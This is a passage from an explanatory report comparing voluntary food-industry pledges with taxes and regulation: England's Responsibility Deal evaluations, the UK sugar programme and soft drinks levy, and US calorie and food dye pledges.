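Companies could also choose which pledges to sign. Most of the restaurant chains that had agreed to print calories on their menus declined to sign the calorie reduction pledge. By June 2015 the deal had 776 partners, but Magnusson and Reeve report that only 78 had joined the 2012 salt pledge and between 9 and 15 had joined each of the pledges on salt in catering.

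### Marketing, price and sugar

*Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (Knai, Petticrew et al., 2015) compared six of the eight food pledges with the research on what improves people's diets. It found that the pledges did not include the most effective measures, which were changing prices, restricting marketing and reducing sugar. Only the pledge on fruit and vegetables mentioned price. Many of the pledges instead relied on informing customers. The more rigorous research reviews suggested that calorie counts on menus do not reduce the calories people order.

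Marketing was missing from the pledges even though the government had called it one of the four "pillars" of the food work, according to *Who sets the agenda?* (2016), a briefing by the campaign group Sustain based on the steering group's papers and minutes. The network tried for years to agree a pledge on promotions but failed, which Jebb called "deeply disappointing". She told Just Food that voluntary progress had been "slow and inadequate" and that industry could hardly complain if a government now chose to regulate.

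The free-rider problem described earlier would be worst here. A supermarket that stops running price promotions on biscuits can expect to lose sales immediately to a nearby competitor, a risk it doesn't take by publishing a leaflet about healthy eating.

Sugar is a less clear case. Jebb doubted that a separate sugar pledge would add much, because companies were already cutting sugar in soft drinks and confectionery under the calorie pledge. Knai and colleagues replied, in effect, that the companies' progress reports did not support this. They also noted that British households bought 11% more sugar in 2014 than in 2006, although most of that period came before the deal.

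### How the evaluators judged additionality

The Department of Health paid a research unit at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) to evaluate the deal. While planning the evaluation, Petticrew, Eastmure and colleagues (2013) concluded in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* that they probably could not measure the deal's effect on health. Better diets take years to affect disease rates, and many other things affect those rates in the meantime. The deal covered the whole country, so there was no unaffected group to use as a comparison. Companies that stayed out were a doubtful comparison because they may have differed in other ways from those that joined. Most of the pledges were too vague to test individually.

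In November 2013, Knai and colleagues collected companies' delivery plans for the food pledges and tried to judge from each plan whether the company would have taken the same actions without the Responsibility Deal. Two researchers coded each plan separately, compared their answers, and settled disagreements with help from a third.

The researchers illustrated the codes with invented plans. If a company promised to raise the vegetable content of its dishes by 10% by a given date, they counted the action as a result of the deal. If it had already cut saturated fat in 80% of its products and promised to do the rest, they counted the remaining work as potentially a result. If it said it had been reducing calories for years, they did not count that work as a result. Separate codes covered plans with too little information and signatories that had filed no plan.

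LSHTM's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response* (2015) gives the equivalent figures for the alcohol pledges.

| Pledges | Actions listed | Likely due to the deal | Potentially due to the deal | Already done or under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 312 | 82 (26%) | 116 (37%) | 114 (37%) |
| Alcohol | 432 | 49 (11%) | 104 (24%) | 279 (65%) |

In the other two networks, the share likely due to the deal was 15% for physical activity and 7% for health at work.

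Thirty-seven of the 81 signatories to the salt pledge listed reformulation in their plans, and the evaluators judged that the deal had motivated none of it. This is weaker evidence against the deal than it seems, because the pledge reused the Food Standards Agency's targets and many signatories were presumably working towards them before the deal existed.

The 26% for food is a judgement, and its accuracy depends a good deal on the 116 actions in the middle column. Knai and colleagues describe these actions as "potentially brought about" by the deal in their results, but as possibly already under way in their summary. Even if every other code is right, the deal could have prompted anywhere from 26% to 63% of the food actions, depending on how many of the 116 it prompted.

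The other codes could be wrong too. The evaluators accepted the plans as written, so a company that presented an old project as new would have got credit for it, and they say this made their estimates generous. But companies had little guidance on how to write a plan, and some may have understated what they were doing. The coding also can't identify work that began before 2011 but would have stopped without the deal. And it gives every action equal weight, so a recipe card counts as much as a new recipe for a best-selling ready meal.

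Knai and colleagues defend the method by noting that 96% of the progress reports for 2013 were consistent with the original plans. This suggests the plans were a fair guide to what companies later reported doing, but it is not evidence of what they would have done without the deal.

Better evidence comes from interviews that Durand, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) conducted in 2013 and 2014 for *An evaluation of the Public Health Responsibility Deal*. They spoke to 50 people, mostly from partner businesses, and promised them anonymity. Many said they had picked pledges that matched work they were already doing or planning. One interviewee called two of their company's pledges "no-brainers" and asked, "we were already doing it, so why not sign to it?" A business gains nothing by telling a government-funded researcher this, so it is probably true.

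A few partners said the deal had led them to take up issues they might not otherwise have considered, or to act sooner than they would have. Some had met salt targets quickly by buying lower-salt versions of products from their suppliers.

Durand and colleagues also asked why businesses had joined. The main reason was reputation, and fewer mentioned avoiding legislation. That fits the circumstances, since a company could get most of the reputational benefit by signing, and ministers had said they would consider legislation if progress was inadequate but had given no details or timetable.

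### What companies reported

Among alcohol signatories, 92% filed reports in 2013 and 75% did in 2014, but the reports were mainly descriptive. About 15% of those filed in 2014 were identical to the previous year's. Across the whole deal, up to a third of companies missed the 2014 deadline, according to the trade magazine The Grocer.

The food reports were patchier. About half of the signatories that Knai and colleagues checked on menu labelling had reported for 2014, and only nine had given figures that could be compared with 2012. All nine showed some progress, but one also reported that the share of its outlets with calorie labels had fallen from 100% to 17%. The evaluators couldn't tell whether the company had removed the labels or changed its definition of an outlet.

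The salt form was the most quantitative, with questions on how many of the 80 salt targets applied to a company's products, how many it had met and how many it was on course to meet. Knai and colleagues tabulated the answers of 25 companies, but only about half of these had said in both 2012 and 2014 how many targets applied to them. One company went from meeting 4 targets to meeting 20, but the number it said applied to it had also risen, from 14 to 55. The evaluators gave up trying to work out a trend.

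On its form for the calorie pledge, the department told companies that they "may wish" to compare their current activity with what they had done before signing. Only one organisation supplied a separate report with that comparison. The saturated fat pledge produced no data over time.

Some of the companies' reports also became unavailable. The department told the evaluators that a company's 2014 report overwrote its 2013 report. Most of the 2012 reports had been taken off the website, though the department later put collected reports back up.

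Nobody independent checked what companies reported. If a company wrote that it had reformulated a range of soups, no laboratory test or sales record supported the claim, and often it included no figure to test. Some effects would have been hard for companies to measure anyway. One business told Durand and colleagues that it could offer customers lower-calorie choices, "but I don't control what they eat".

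Panjwani and Caraher point to a political effect of the poor reporting. The government had said it might legislate if the deal failed, but without baselines or numbers it could not easily show that the calorie pledge had failed. Companies could therefore expect vaguer reports to delay legislation for longer.

### The defence of the deal

Jebb welcomed the evaluation when it came out in 2015. She told Just Food that a huge amount had been done that "probably wouldn't have happened otherwise", and that some existing work might have stopped without the deal. She read the figures as showing that at least a third, and possibly two-thirds, of the pledged actions were new.

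The Food and Drink Federation, the manufacturers' trade body, also told The Grocer that the deal had motivated "up to around two thirds" of the actions. The federation and Jebb both count the 116 doubtful actions in the deal's favour, which brings the total to 63%. That is a fair upper limit, but Jebb's lower limit of a third is too high because the evaluators were reasonably confident about only 26% of the actions.

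Jebb's point about work that might have stopped is harder to dismiss. Companies do abandon reformulation, as Campbell's did with its soups, and a public pledge could make that more embarrassing. The evaluators' method would have missed this benefit. But nobody has shown how often pledges kept companies from stopping, and Jebb, as the deal's food chair, was not a neutral judge. In FoodNavigator's *Voluntary public health measures 'can only go so far'*, she said she was proud of the results but thought that promotions might need mandatory rules.

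Elsewhere in the industry, an editorial in The Grocer accused the evaluators of "obvious ideological hatred" of voluntary approaches and noted that their report on food had appeared on the day of the 2015 general election. The editorial offered no evidence that bias had affected the coding, and the trade federation used the same figures. It also agreed with the evaluators about the reporting, calling it "a total fiasco".

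Criticism also came from the opposite direction. In *Response to Petticrew and colleagues* (2014), Panjwani and Caraher argued that the evaluators risked studying the deal's processes at length without asking whether people were eating fewer calories. The evaluators had good reasons to think they couldn't measure effects on health, but calories sold are easier to measure than disease. Panjwani and Caraher suggested using the industry's own data on packaged food.

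The companies that had done the most also had reasons to dislike the system. Several complained to Durand and colleagues that rivals had stayed out without penalty or had claimed credit for old work. Some wanted the deal to have "more teeth", although a significant number of businesses rejected formal sanctions. The Food and Drink Federation conceded that its members had been criticised where they deserved credit because of poor reporting. The British Retail Consortium, which represents the supermarkets, said it would not agree to another voluntary deal without better monitoring and clearer health targets.

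## Sugar in the UK: a voluntary target beside a tax

In 2016, the year after the Responsibility Deal stopped functioning, the UK government asked food companies to cut the sugar in their products by 20% by 2020, with no penalty for missing the target. That same year it announced a tax on sugary soft drinks, which companies began paying in 2018. By 2020 average sugar content had fallen by 3.5% in shop-bought foods and by 46% in soft drinks.

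The tax clearly did more, but these two figures exaggerate the difference, because it is much easier to take sugar out of lemonade than out of chocolate. Sweetened milk drinks are a better comparison. They had a voluntary target and no tax, and their sugar fell by 29.7%, but ministers had said they might tax these drinks next.

### The voluntary target

The target covered ten kinds of food, including biscuits, breakfast cereals, chocolate and yogurt, which together supply about a third of the sugar children consume. Tedstone, Targett and colleagues (2017) explained in *Sugar Reduction* that companies could meet it by changing their recipes, selling smaller portions, or steering customers towards their less sugary products. The government wanted a cut of 5% in the first year.

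Public Health England ran the programme, which avoided some of the Responsibility Deal's faults. It had a numerical target and a 2015 baseline. Officials measured progress with data bought from Kantar rather than relying on companies' own reports. Kantar is a market research company that tracks the shopping of about 30,000 households and takes sugar content mainly from food labels.

Officials could verify companies' results, but they couldn't publish everything they learned. Kantar's terms required them to get a company's permission before naming it alongside its results. Of the 106 businesses they asked, 58 agreed, 5 refused and 43 never replied. A company with poor results could therefore avoid being named by not replying.

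The threat behind the target was vague. Tedstone and colleagues wrote that ministers would use the progress reports to decide "whether alternative levers need to be considered", a phrase that mentions neither a law nor a date.

### How the levy works

The Soft Drinks Industry Levy is a tax on companies that make or import soft drinks with added sugar. At first, they paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and 24p a litre on drinks with 8 grams or more. Pure fruit juice, drinks that were at least 75% milk, and the drinks of very small producers were exempt.

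Suppose a company sells 10 million litres a year of a lemonade with 10 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. Its tax bill depends on how far it changes the recipe:

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g (original recipe) | 24p | £2.4 million |
| 8.1 g | 24p | £2.4 million |
| 7.9 g | 18p | £1.8 million |
| 5.1 g | 18p | £1.8 million |
| 4.9 g | 0p | £0 |
| 2 g | 0p | £0 |

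A company that cuts a drink's sugar from 10 grams per 100ml to 8.1 removes almost a fifth of it but saves no tax, while a cut from 5.1 grams to 4.9 removes only 4% and saves 18p a litre. The tax therefore gives the company a strong reason to get just below 5 grams, but no reason to go further.

A company deciding whether to meet a voluntary target has to guess how likely a law is and what its rivals will do. The lemonade maker doesn't have to guess about either, because the law is certain and the tax it owes depends only on its own recipe. That also means it can't free ride on other companies' sugar cuts. A rival that keeps its drink sweet to win customers pays 24p a litre.

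George Osborne, then chancellor, announced the levy in March 2016, giving companies two years to change their recipes before it took effect in April 2018. They changed their recipes more than the government expected. The government had forecast £520 million in revenue for the first year but collected only £240 million, according to its consultation response, *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025).

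### The results in 2020

The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, which took over the programme in 2021, published the final results for food in *Sugar reduction* (2022). They compare 2015 with the year to September 2020 and cover products that people bought in shops and took home. The first column of figures is the change in the sales-weighted average.

| Product | Sugar per 100 g or 100 ml | Amount sold | Total sugar sold |
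|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereals | −14.9% | +4.2% | −11.3% |
| Yogurts and fromage frais | −13.5% | −5.0% | −18.4% |
| Ice cream, lollies and sorbets | −7.2% | +18.7% | +10.2% |
| Biscuits | −3.1% | +12.3% | +9.5% |
| Sweets | −2.8% | +12.2% | +9.6% |
| Chocolate | −0.9% | +27.8% | +26.9% |
| All foods in the programme | −3.5% | +8.1% | +7.1% |
| Soft drinks within the levy's scope | −46.0% | +21.3% | −34.3% |

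(The sales totals for all foods leave out cakes and "morning goods", such as pastries and buns, because officials had improved their data on these products during the programme. The figures for soft drinks include those with too little sugar to be taxed.)

No category of food reached the 20% target, and very few companies did. The average sugar content of the foods that officials could compare in cafés, restaurants and takeaways hardly changed between 2017 and 2020. Officials could not test whether these changes were statistically significant, so some of the smaller ones may be due to chance.

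Companies sold 7.1% more sugar in these foods even though the average product contained less. Officials calculated the total by multiplying each product's sugar content by the amount sold and adding up the results. The total rose because people bought more food and switched to more sugary kinds. Extra chocolate sales added about 46,000 tonnes of sugar a year, while lower-sugar recipes for breakfast cereals helped to remove only about 9,000.

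Based on the published tonnages for eight of the ten categories, people would have bought 5.3% less sugar in 2020 than in 2015 if they had bought the same amount of each category. But they bought 8.1% more food overall, and their shift towards chocolate and other sugary categories raised total sugar by a further 4.6%. Multiplying the three changes (0.947 × 1.081 × 1.046) gives the 7.1% rise.

The 5.3% figure is probably a better measure of how much the food itself changed than the 3.5% figure, though it is still imperfect because people also switch products within a category. For example, the average sugar content of sweet spreads and sauces fell by 10.1%, largely because people bought more peanut butter.

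The 3.5% figure may, however, overstate the fall in the sugar content of what people bought. Dividing the tonnes of sugar by the tonnes of food gives 26.0 grams per 100 grams in 2015 and 25.8 in 2020, a fall of 0.9%. That calculation leaves out cakes and morning goods, which the official 3.5% includes. Officials had data on about 50% more morning goods in 2020 than in 2017, and these contain relatively little sugar, so the additional data may have lowered the official average.

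The pandemic explains some of the growth in sales. The 2020 data include its first six months, when people stockpiled food and ate more at home. But sales of the programme's foods had already risen by 3.4% by 2019, and sales of chocolate by 16.3%.

The change in what people bought also makes it harder to judge companies by their overall averages. Sugar fell by 6.3% in supermarkets' own-label foods and by only 1.0% in manufacturers' brands, yet manufacturers made larger cuts in most categories. Their overall figure is worse partly because chocolate and sweets make up a larger share of their sales.

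### Whether the comparison is fair

*Sugar reduction* concludes that a voluntary programme "can deliver progress, change and innovation". Its examples include soft drinks, the products the government had taxed. Without them, the evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from cereals, yogurts and milk drinks.

There is still a good technical reason to expect smaller sugar cuts in food than in drinks. A drinks company can replace sugar with a tiny amount of an intense sweetener and make up the volume with water. Sugar is more than half the weight of an average chocolate bar, so a chocolate company has to replace it with another solid ingredient, which changes the taste and texture. Tedstone and colleagues accepted in 2017 that sugar would be harder to remove from chocolate, but they expected companies to compensate in other ways, such as smaller portions.

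The average single serving of chocolate fell by 3.2%, from 173 calories to 168, while the average serving of sweets grew by 4.4%. Companies can make a chocolate bar smaller without finding a new sweetener, so technical limits can't fully explain the poor result.

They also can't easily explain why companies selling similar foods had such different results. Average sugar content fell by 13% in Mars Wrigley's sweets and 15% in Tesco's, but by only 1% in Haribo's. In breakfast cereals, it fell by 20% at PepsiCo and 6% at Cereal Partners. Some of these differences may come from changes in which products sold best. Still, the better results suggest that many companies could have cut considerably more sugar than they did, even if hardly any food company could have matched the 46% reduction in soft drinks.

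Another objection is that drinks companies were already cutting sugar before the levy. Some had promised to do so under the Responsibility Deal's calorie pledge. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* (Hashem, He and MacGregor, 2019) compared the labels of 83 fizzy drinks in May 2014 and April 2018 and found that average sugar content had fallen from 9.1 to 5.3 grams per 100 millilitres. It checked the labels only at those two dates, so it can't show how much of the fall came before Osborne's announcement.

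Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tried to separate the levy's effect from the earlier trend. They used a controlled interrupted time series, which extends the method Laverty and colleagues used for salt by running the same analysis on products outside the policy. If those products change in the same way, something other than the policy is probably responsible.

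Scarborough and colleagues collected about 210,000 observations of drinks on the websites of three supermarkets between September 2015 and February 2019. For each date they calculated the share of drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. Their comparison group was fruit juices and milk-based drinks, which were exempt from the levy. The last four columns below show how many percentage points the share was above or below the earlier trend.

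| Drinks | Share over 5 g before the announcement | May 2016 | February 2018 | May 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drinks within the levy's scope | 51.7% | −0.1 | −19.5 | −30.7 | −33.8 |
| Branded | 57.9% | −1.1 | −23.8 | −38.3 | −43.5 |
| Supermarket own-brand | 34.8% | +2.5 | −11.5 | −12.2 | −9.4 |
| Exempt juices and milk drinks | 68.1% | +0.6 | −5.8 | −6.9 | −7.9 |

By February 2019, 15.4% of the drinks within the levy's scope had more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml, compared with about 49% expected from the earlier trend. The timing also suggests that the levy caused the drop. Nothing had changed 50 days after the announcement, and about a third of the eventual effect appeared in the hundred days around the date companies started paying.

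The objection about earlier cuts applies mainly to supermarkets' own-brand drinks. Their sugar content was already falling before the levy was announced, so the levy's estimated effect on them is only 9.4 points. The estimated effect on branded drinks is more than four times as large.

These estimates have weaknesses. The researchers had only about six months of data from before the announcement, and they extrapolated the trend in those months over almost three years. They also counted products, not sales, so an obscure cola had the same weight as a bestseller.

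The exempt drinks changed too, ending 7.9 points below their own trend. Scarborough and colleagues saw little evidence in this that the levy had affected them. A more cautious approach is to subtract the 7.9 points, in case something else was lowering sugar in all drinks, which would still leave a large effect of about 26 points. But that may subtract too much, because some exempt drinks were milk drinks whose makers had reason to fear a tax of their own.

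The reduction in sugar has also lasted. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, a later study of one large supermarket, found that the share of drinks below the 5-gram threshold kept rising gradually until March 2020. By 2024, according to *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, average sugar content was 47% lower than in 2015. It has barely fallen since 2020, as we would expect once most drinks were below the threshold. But companies have not put the sugar back, the way Campbell's did with salt. A drinks company that did so would have to pay the levy on every litre it sold.

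Companies can also keep a sugary recipe and pay the tax. Between 2015 and 2020, average sugar content fell by 66% in Suntory's drinks and 57% in Britvic's but only 22% in Coca-Cola's. Drinks with 8 grams or more of sugar per 100 ml still made up 9% of the litres people bought for home in 2020, down from 27%.

### Milk drinks: a voluntary target and a threatened tax

Bottled milkshakes and iced coffees were exempt from the levy, so in May 2018 Public Health England set companies a voluntary target to cut the sugar in them by 20% by 2021. By 2020 the sales-weighted average sugar content of these drinks had fallen by 29.7%.

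This figure isn't directly comparable with the 46% for soft drinks, because it covers three years instead of five and counts only added sugar, not the lactose naturally present in milk. Even so, sugar fell far more in milk drinks than in any food in the voluntary programme.

Ministers had raised the prospect of taxing milk drinks, although accounts differ on how firm the threat was. When officials set the target in 2018, the Treasury was already due to review the exemption in 2020. In its second childhood obesity plan, published in June 2018, the government promised to consider adding milk drinks to the levy, according to a policy timeline from the Health Foundation, a charity. The campaign group Sustain says the government had warned manufacturers that the levy would apply unless they met the target.

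The government committed only to considering a tax, so Sustain's account may overstate the threat. Still, milk drink companies knew which tax they might face, what it would cost them and roughly when ministers would decide, while chocolate companies had been told only about "alternative levers".

Judith Bryans, chief executive of the trade body Dairy UK, said the results showed "the willingness and ambition of industry", as reported in DairyReporter's *UK sugar reduction figures show improvements in dairy sector* (2020). Companies may well have been willing, but they might have been less willing without the prospect of a tax.

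The timing fits the threat of a tax reasonably well. Public Health England reported a fall of 22% in the programme's third year, and the fall had reached 29.7% a year later. It then slowed, reaching only 32.4% by 2024. By then the original review date had passed without a tax, though companies may also have run out of easy cuts.

The levy applies only to packaged drinks, so it was unlikely to apply to milkshakes made at the counter in cafés and restaurants. The voluntary target did cover these milkshakes, and their average sugar content rose by 12.7% between 2017 and 2020. This is weak evidence, because officials had data on only 65 of them in 2017 and 47 in 2020, and warned that the products differed between the two years. Sugar in other café drinks, such as coffee and hot chocolate, fell by 10.2%, although the levy didn't apply to those either.

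Yogurt drinks fit the threat explanation less well. They too were exempt from the levy and had a 20% target, but their sugar had fallen by only 7.1% by 2020. Officials did not add them to the programme until January 2019, so companies had less time. Their makers may also have thought a tax on yogurt unlikely, and they later argued that yogurt drinks were too nutritious to count as soft drinks.

Even among bottled milk drinks, results varied widely between companies. Sugar fell by 52% at Morrisons and 47% at Tesco, but by 15% at FrieslandCampina, 5% at the Co-op and 4% at Aldi. This is the free-rider problem again, because companies that missed the target by a wide margin benefited from an average that beat it.

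The threat probably contributed to the fall in sugar in milk drinks, but nobody has measured how much. A comparison with chocolate can't isolate its effect, because milk drink makers faced a more believable threat and also had a product from which sugar is easier to remove. No group of milk drink companies had the same target without the threat, so there is no counterfactual like the one Scarborough and colleagues built for the levy.

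### The extension of the levy

In November 2025 the government decided to tax milk drinks, even though their sugar content had fallen by 32.4% against a target of 20%. *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* cites that fall as evidence that companies can take sugar out of these drinks, and says that ending the exemption will "level the playing field" with other soft drinks. Yogurt drinks, whose sugar content had fallen by only 15.2% by 2024, and sweetened plant-based milks will also lose their exemptions.

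This could make companies less willing to act voluntarily in future. In the earlier invented example, a firm spends 4 million on voluntary action because this lowers the chance of a law that would cost it 10 million from 50% to 10%. If the chance stays at 50% whatever the firm does, acting costs 7 million on average (the 4 million, plus half of the remaining 6 million). Waiting costs 5 million on average, so the firm should wait. The milk drink companies may have done better, because their cuts may have delayed the tax.

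The government is also lowering the threshold from 5 grams to 4.5, because companies have cut sugar to just below 5 grams, as the lemonade example predicts. *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Brogaard and Vyas, 2026), a study for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, found that drinks with just under 5 grams made up 2% of the litres sold before the levy and about 8% now.

Officials had first proposed a threshold of 4 grams from April 2027. Drinks companies replied that many products already had as little sugar as was technically possible, and accused the government of "moving the goalposts". Ministers settled on 4.5 grams and gave companies another nine months. They also promised no further changes to the levy during this Parliament, so companies that meet the new threshold need not expect a lower one for a few years.

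Brogaard and Vyas estimate that the original levy reduced the calories people bought by 18 per person per day, nearly 80% of it through changed recipes. They expect the new rules to reduce calories by only 0.3 per person per day. The extension affects a smaller part of the market, and a company can escape the tax by lowering a drink's sugar from 4.9 grams per 100 ml to 4.4.

Brogaard and Vyas calculate that changing recipes could now reduce sugar by less than leaving them alone would. If companies kept their recipes, the tax would raise prices and some customers would switch to drinks with much less sugar. A small recipe change avoids the tax and removes that incentive to switch. They estimate that raising the top rate by about 7p a litre would reduce average sugar consumption just as much, and would do more for the households that buy the most sugar. By March 2026 the tax's two rates were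 19.4p and 25.9p a litre.

Ministers have not extended the tax to food. In their consultation response, they cite "significant practical difficulties" and say they will rely on voluntary and regulatory measures, including compulsory reporting of healthy food sales.

Lactose was the main practical difficulty in taxing milk drinks. Under the new rules, a company subtracts most of the naturally occurring lactose before comparing a drink with the threshold. A milkshake with 9 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, including 4 grams of lactose, would count as having 5 grams, and the company would pay the lower rate. The levy still does not apply to plain milk and other milk drinks without added sugar.

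The government published draft legislation on 13 July 2026. The lower threshold and the tax on milk drinks will both take effect on 1 January 2028, according to *Changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026) from HMRC, the UK's tax authority.

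## Calorie and food dye pledges in the United States

In 2010, sixteen American food companies promised that by 2015 they would sell 1.5 trillion fewer calories a year than in 2007. Independent researchers found from sales data that by 2012 the companies had cut more than four times that amount. They also found that the cut would have been larger if the trend from before the pledge had continued.

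In 2025 the US health department said it would work with food companies to remove petroleum-based dyes from food by the end of 2026. It had no formal agreement with the companies. By late November 2026 the official deadline had moved to the end of 2027, and companies had completed 12 of the 32 pledges on the government's list.

### The calorie pledge and who checked it

The sixteen companies, which included Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, Kraft and Mars, had set up the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation in October 2009. They formalised their pledge in May 2010 in an agreement with a charity whose honorary chair was Michelle Obama, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues, 2025).

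Slining, Ng and Popkin (2013), in *Food Companies’ Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet*, calculated that the target of 1.5 trillion calories a year was only about 14 a day for each American, or 2.2% of the calories the companies had sold in 2007. The target was based on estimates of how much less Americans would have to eat to avoid gaining too much weight. The companies supplied about a quarter of the calories Americans ate, so they took on a quarter of the reduction. The target did not take into account whether their sales were already falling.

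The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid researchers at the University of North Carolina to evaluate the pledge. The foundation's *Food Companies' Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet* (2013) says major food companies had never before agreed to an outside evaluation of a voluntary pledge. Blanchard and colleagues list the foundation as a partner in the pledge, so it wasn't a complete outsider, but it appointed a committee of independent scientists to review the work.

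The researchers' main source was Scantrack, a Nielsen database of weekly sales recorded at store checkouts. Scantrack left out Walmart and the warehouse clubs, so the researchers filled the gap with Homescan, a Nielsen panel of more than 50,000 households that scan the barcodes of the food they bring home. They took the calories in each product from its label. They used no confidential company data, and the companies mainly confirmed which products were theirs.

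### Why the companies beat the target so easily

The companies announced in June 2013 that they had passed the 2015 target, before the evaluators had reported, as The Shelby Report (2013) shows. The evaluators agreed. The companies sold 60.4 trillion calories in 2007 and 54 trillion in 2012, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Major Food, Beverage Companies Remove 6.4 Trillion Calories from U.S. Marketplace* (2014), a fall of 10.6%. (Slining and colleagues had earlier put the 2007 figure at 67.3 trillion. The difference between the two estimates is larger than the fall itself, so the result depends heavily on measuring both years in the same way.)

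A second study, *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge* (Ng and Popkin, 2014), estimated what would have happened without the pledge. The Responsibility Deal's evaluators in England had to judge this from companies' own plans, but Ng and Popkin had eight years of purchase records from before the pledge. They took the trend in purchases by households with children from 2000 to 2007, adjusted it for the recession, food prices and changes in the households, and compared it with these households' purchases from 2008 to 2012.

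The table shows their comparison alongside the sales figures from Ng, Slining and Popkin's *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge* (2014) and the purchase figures from UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Study shows food and beverage companies exceed caloric cut pledge* (2014). The numbers are changes in daily calories per person between 2007 and 2012.

| Brands | Sold to all Americans | Bought by households with children | Compared with the earlier trend |
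|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 companies | −78 | −66 | Fell less than expected |
| Other national brands | −11 | −23 | Fell more than expected |
| Shops' own brands | about −10 | −12 | Fell more than expected |
| All packaged food and drink | −99 | −101 | |

Households with children bought 66 fewer calories a day of the 16 companies' products, but the fall would have been about 108 if the earlier trend had continued. The companies' promise for 2012, a cut of 1 trillion calories, equaled only about 9 calories a day per American. The comparison is rough, because the 9 is an average for all Americans and families with children cut back the most. Even so, the companies could have missed most of the expected fall and still kept their promise.

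The companies' calories were already falling much faster than those of other national brands, so the sales figures alone would have been misleading. They would have suggested that the pledge worked very well, because the companies' calories fell by 78 a day and those of other national brands by only 11, although the two groups had started with similar market shares. Purchases of the other national brands fell by 23 calories, more than expected, so the trend for those brands must have pointed to a smaller fall.

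The shortfall of 42 calories doesn't show that the pledge slowed the companies down. A trend that steep may have been about to flatten anyway, as some critics argued about salt in the UK. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the study counted 2008 as the start of the pledge period, although the companies launched the initiative in late 2009, so any slowdown in 2008 counts against the pledge. The study gives no sign that the pledge sped up the decline in calories, but it can't rule out a small effect after 2010.

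Companies made the pledge in 2010 but measured progress from 2007, so they could count reductions that came before the pledge. Because the pledge covered calories sold, they could also count reductions that had nothing to do with their recipes, such as when a family stopped buying cola or switched to a supermarket's own biscuits.

Changes in recipes probably explain little of the fall. *Changes in Serving Size, Calories, and Sodium Content in Processed Foods* (Clapp, Niederman and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,979 leading branded foods on sale in both 2009 and 2015. Calories per gram fell by only 1.1%, and the average serving shrank by 2.3%. The study leaves out products that companies launched or withdrew between those years, and these may have changed the total more. The North Carolina researchers found that much of the fall in purchases came from sugary drinks, sweets, cakes and biscuits.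 In 2007 the 16 companies had supplied 58% of the calories in fizzy drinks and 64% of those in sweets and chewing gum, so they benefited more than most when families bought less of these.

The same research group found something similar at Walmart, which announced its own healthier food initiative in 2011. The packaged food people bought there became healthier, but no faster than the earlier trend predicted, according to the Global Food Research Program's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation’s Marketplace Pledge*.

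Outsiders could verify with their own data that the companies had kept the calorie pledge, but the pledge required less than the companies were already doing, so it produced little or no measurable additional reduction. Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor unconnected with the company Nestlé, suspected a publicity stunt when the companies made the pledge, and wrote that "every promise helps stave off regulation" (Food Politics, *The food industry’s trillion calorie reduction challenge evaluated*, 2014). The evaluation can't show whether this pledge did so.

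It is also unclear whether the fall lasted. Ng and Popkin found no change in total calories purchased between 2011 and 2012. The group had planned to repeat its analysis for 2015, but the two studies of the pledge that it lists both stop at 2012.

### The understanding on dyes

Petroleum-based dyes such as Red 40 and Yellow 5 give many American sweets, cereals and drinks their bright colours. A California state agency concluded that synthetic dyes can cause hyperactivity in some children. The Consumer Brands Association, which represents large food manufacturers, says research has shown that the colours are safe.

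On 22 April 2025 the US health department, HHS (2025), announced that it would phase out all of these dyes. The FDA would begin to revoke its approval of two, Citrus Red 2 and Orange B, and had already banned a third, Red 3, from food effective January 2027. But for the other six, including Red 40 and Yellow 5, it would only be "working with industry" to eliminate them by the end of 2026.

No formal agreement supported that date. Fortune reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said, "We don't have an agreement, we have an understanding." The next day, the Consumer Brands Association said that "there was no agreement", according to The New York Sun's *Can Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Enforce His Planned Phase-Out* (2025). Food Processing's *Food Industry Says There’s No Agreement to Cut Dyes* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg story reporting that the association had earlier offered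 in a memo to remove the dyes in return for tariff exemptions.

Just Drinks reported that Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, wanted to start "in a friendly way" and see whether companies would act without new rules. He added that officials were exploring every tool they had, a threat of regulation with no date or trigger.

State governments were making a more specific threat. In 2023 California banned Red 3, and in 2024 it barred schools from serving the other common dyes. More than twenty states then introduced bills to limit dyes, and West Virginia became the first to pass a ban covering all food, according to *FDA asked companies to cut food dyes. Is it enough?* by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that campaigns against the dyes. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring warning labels on foods with certain additives, including synthetic dyes.

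A company that sells nationally must either make separate versions for states like these or change its recipe everywhere. Makary said companies did not want to deal with a "patchwork" of rules in 30 states. Covington's *FDA Announces Steps to Phase Out Synthetic Color Additives* (2025) reports that West Virginia's governor spoke at the federal announcement.

Pressure from the states may have prompted the companies' pledges. Nine of the 32 entries on the FDA's list include a promise about schools, usually with an earlier deadline than for other food, and California had already acted on food in schools. But the federal request, the state laws and campaigns by parents all came at about the same time, and nobody has separated their effects. A national voluntary programme could weaken the case for more state laws, if legislators react as the officials did in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments.

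### What companies had delivered by late 2026

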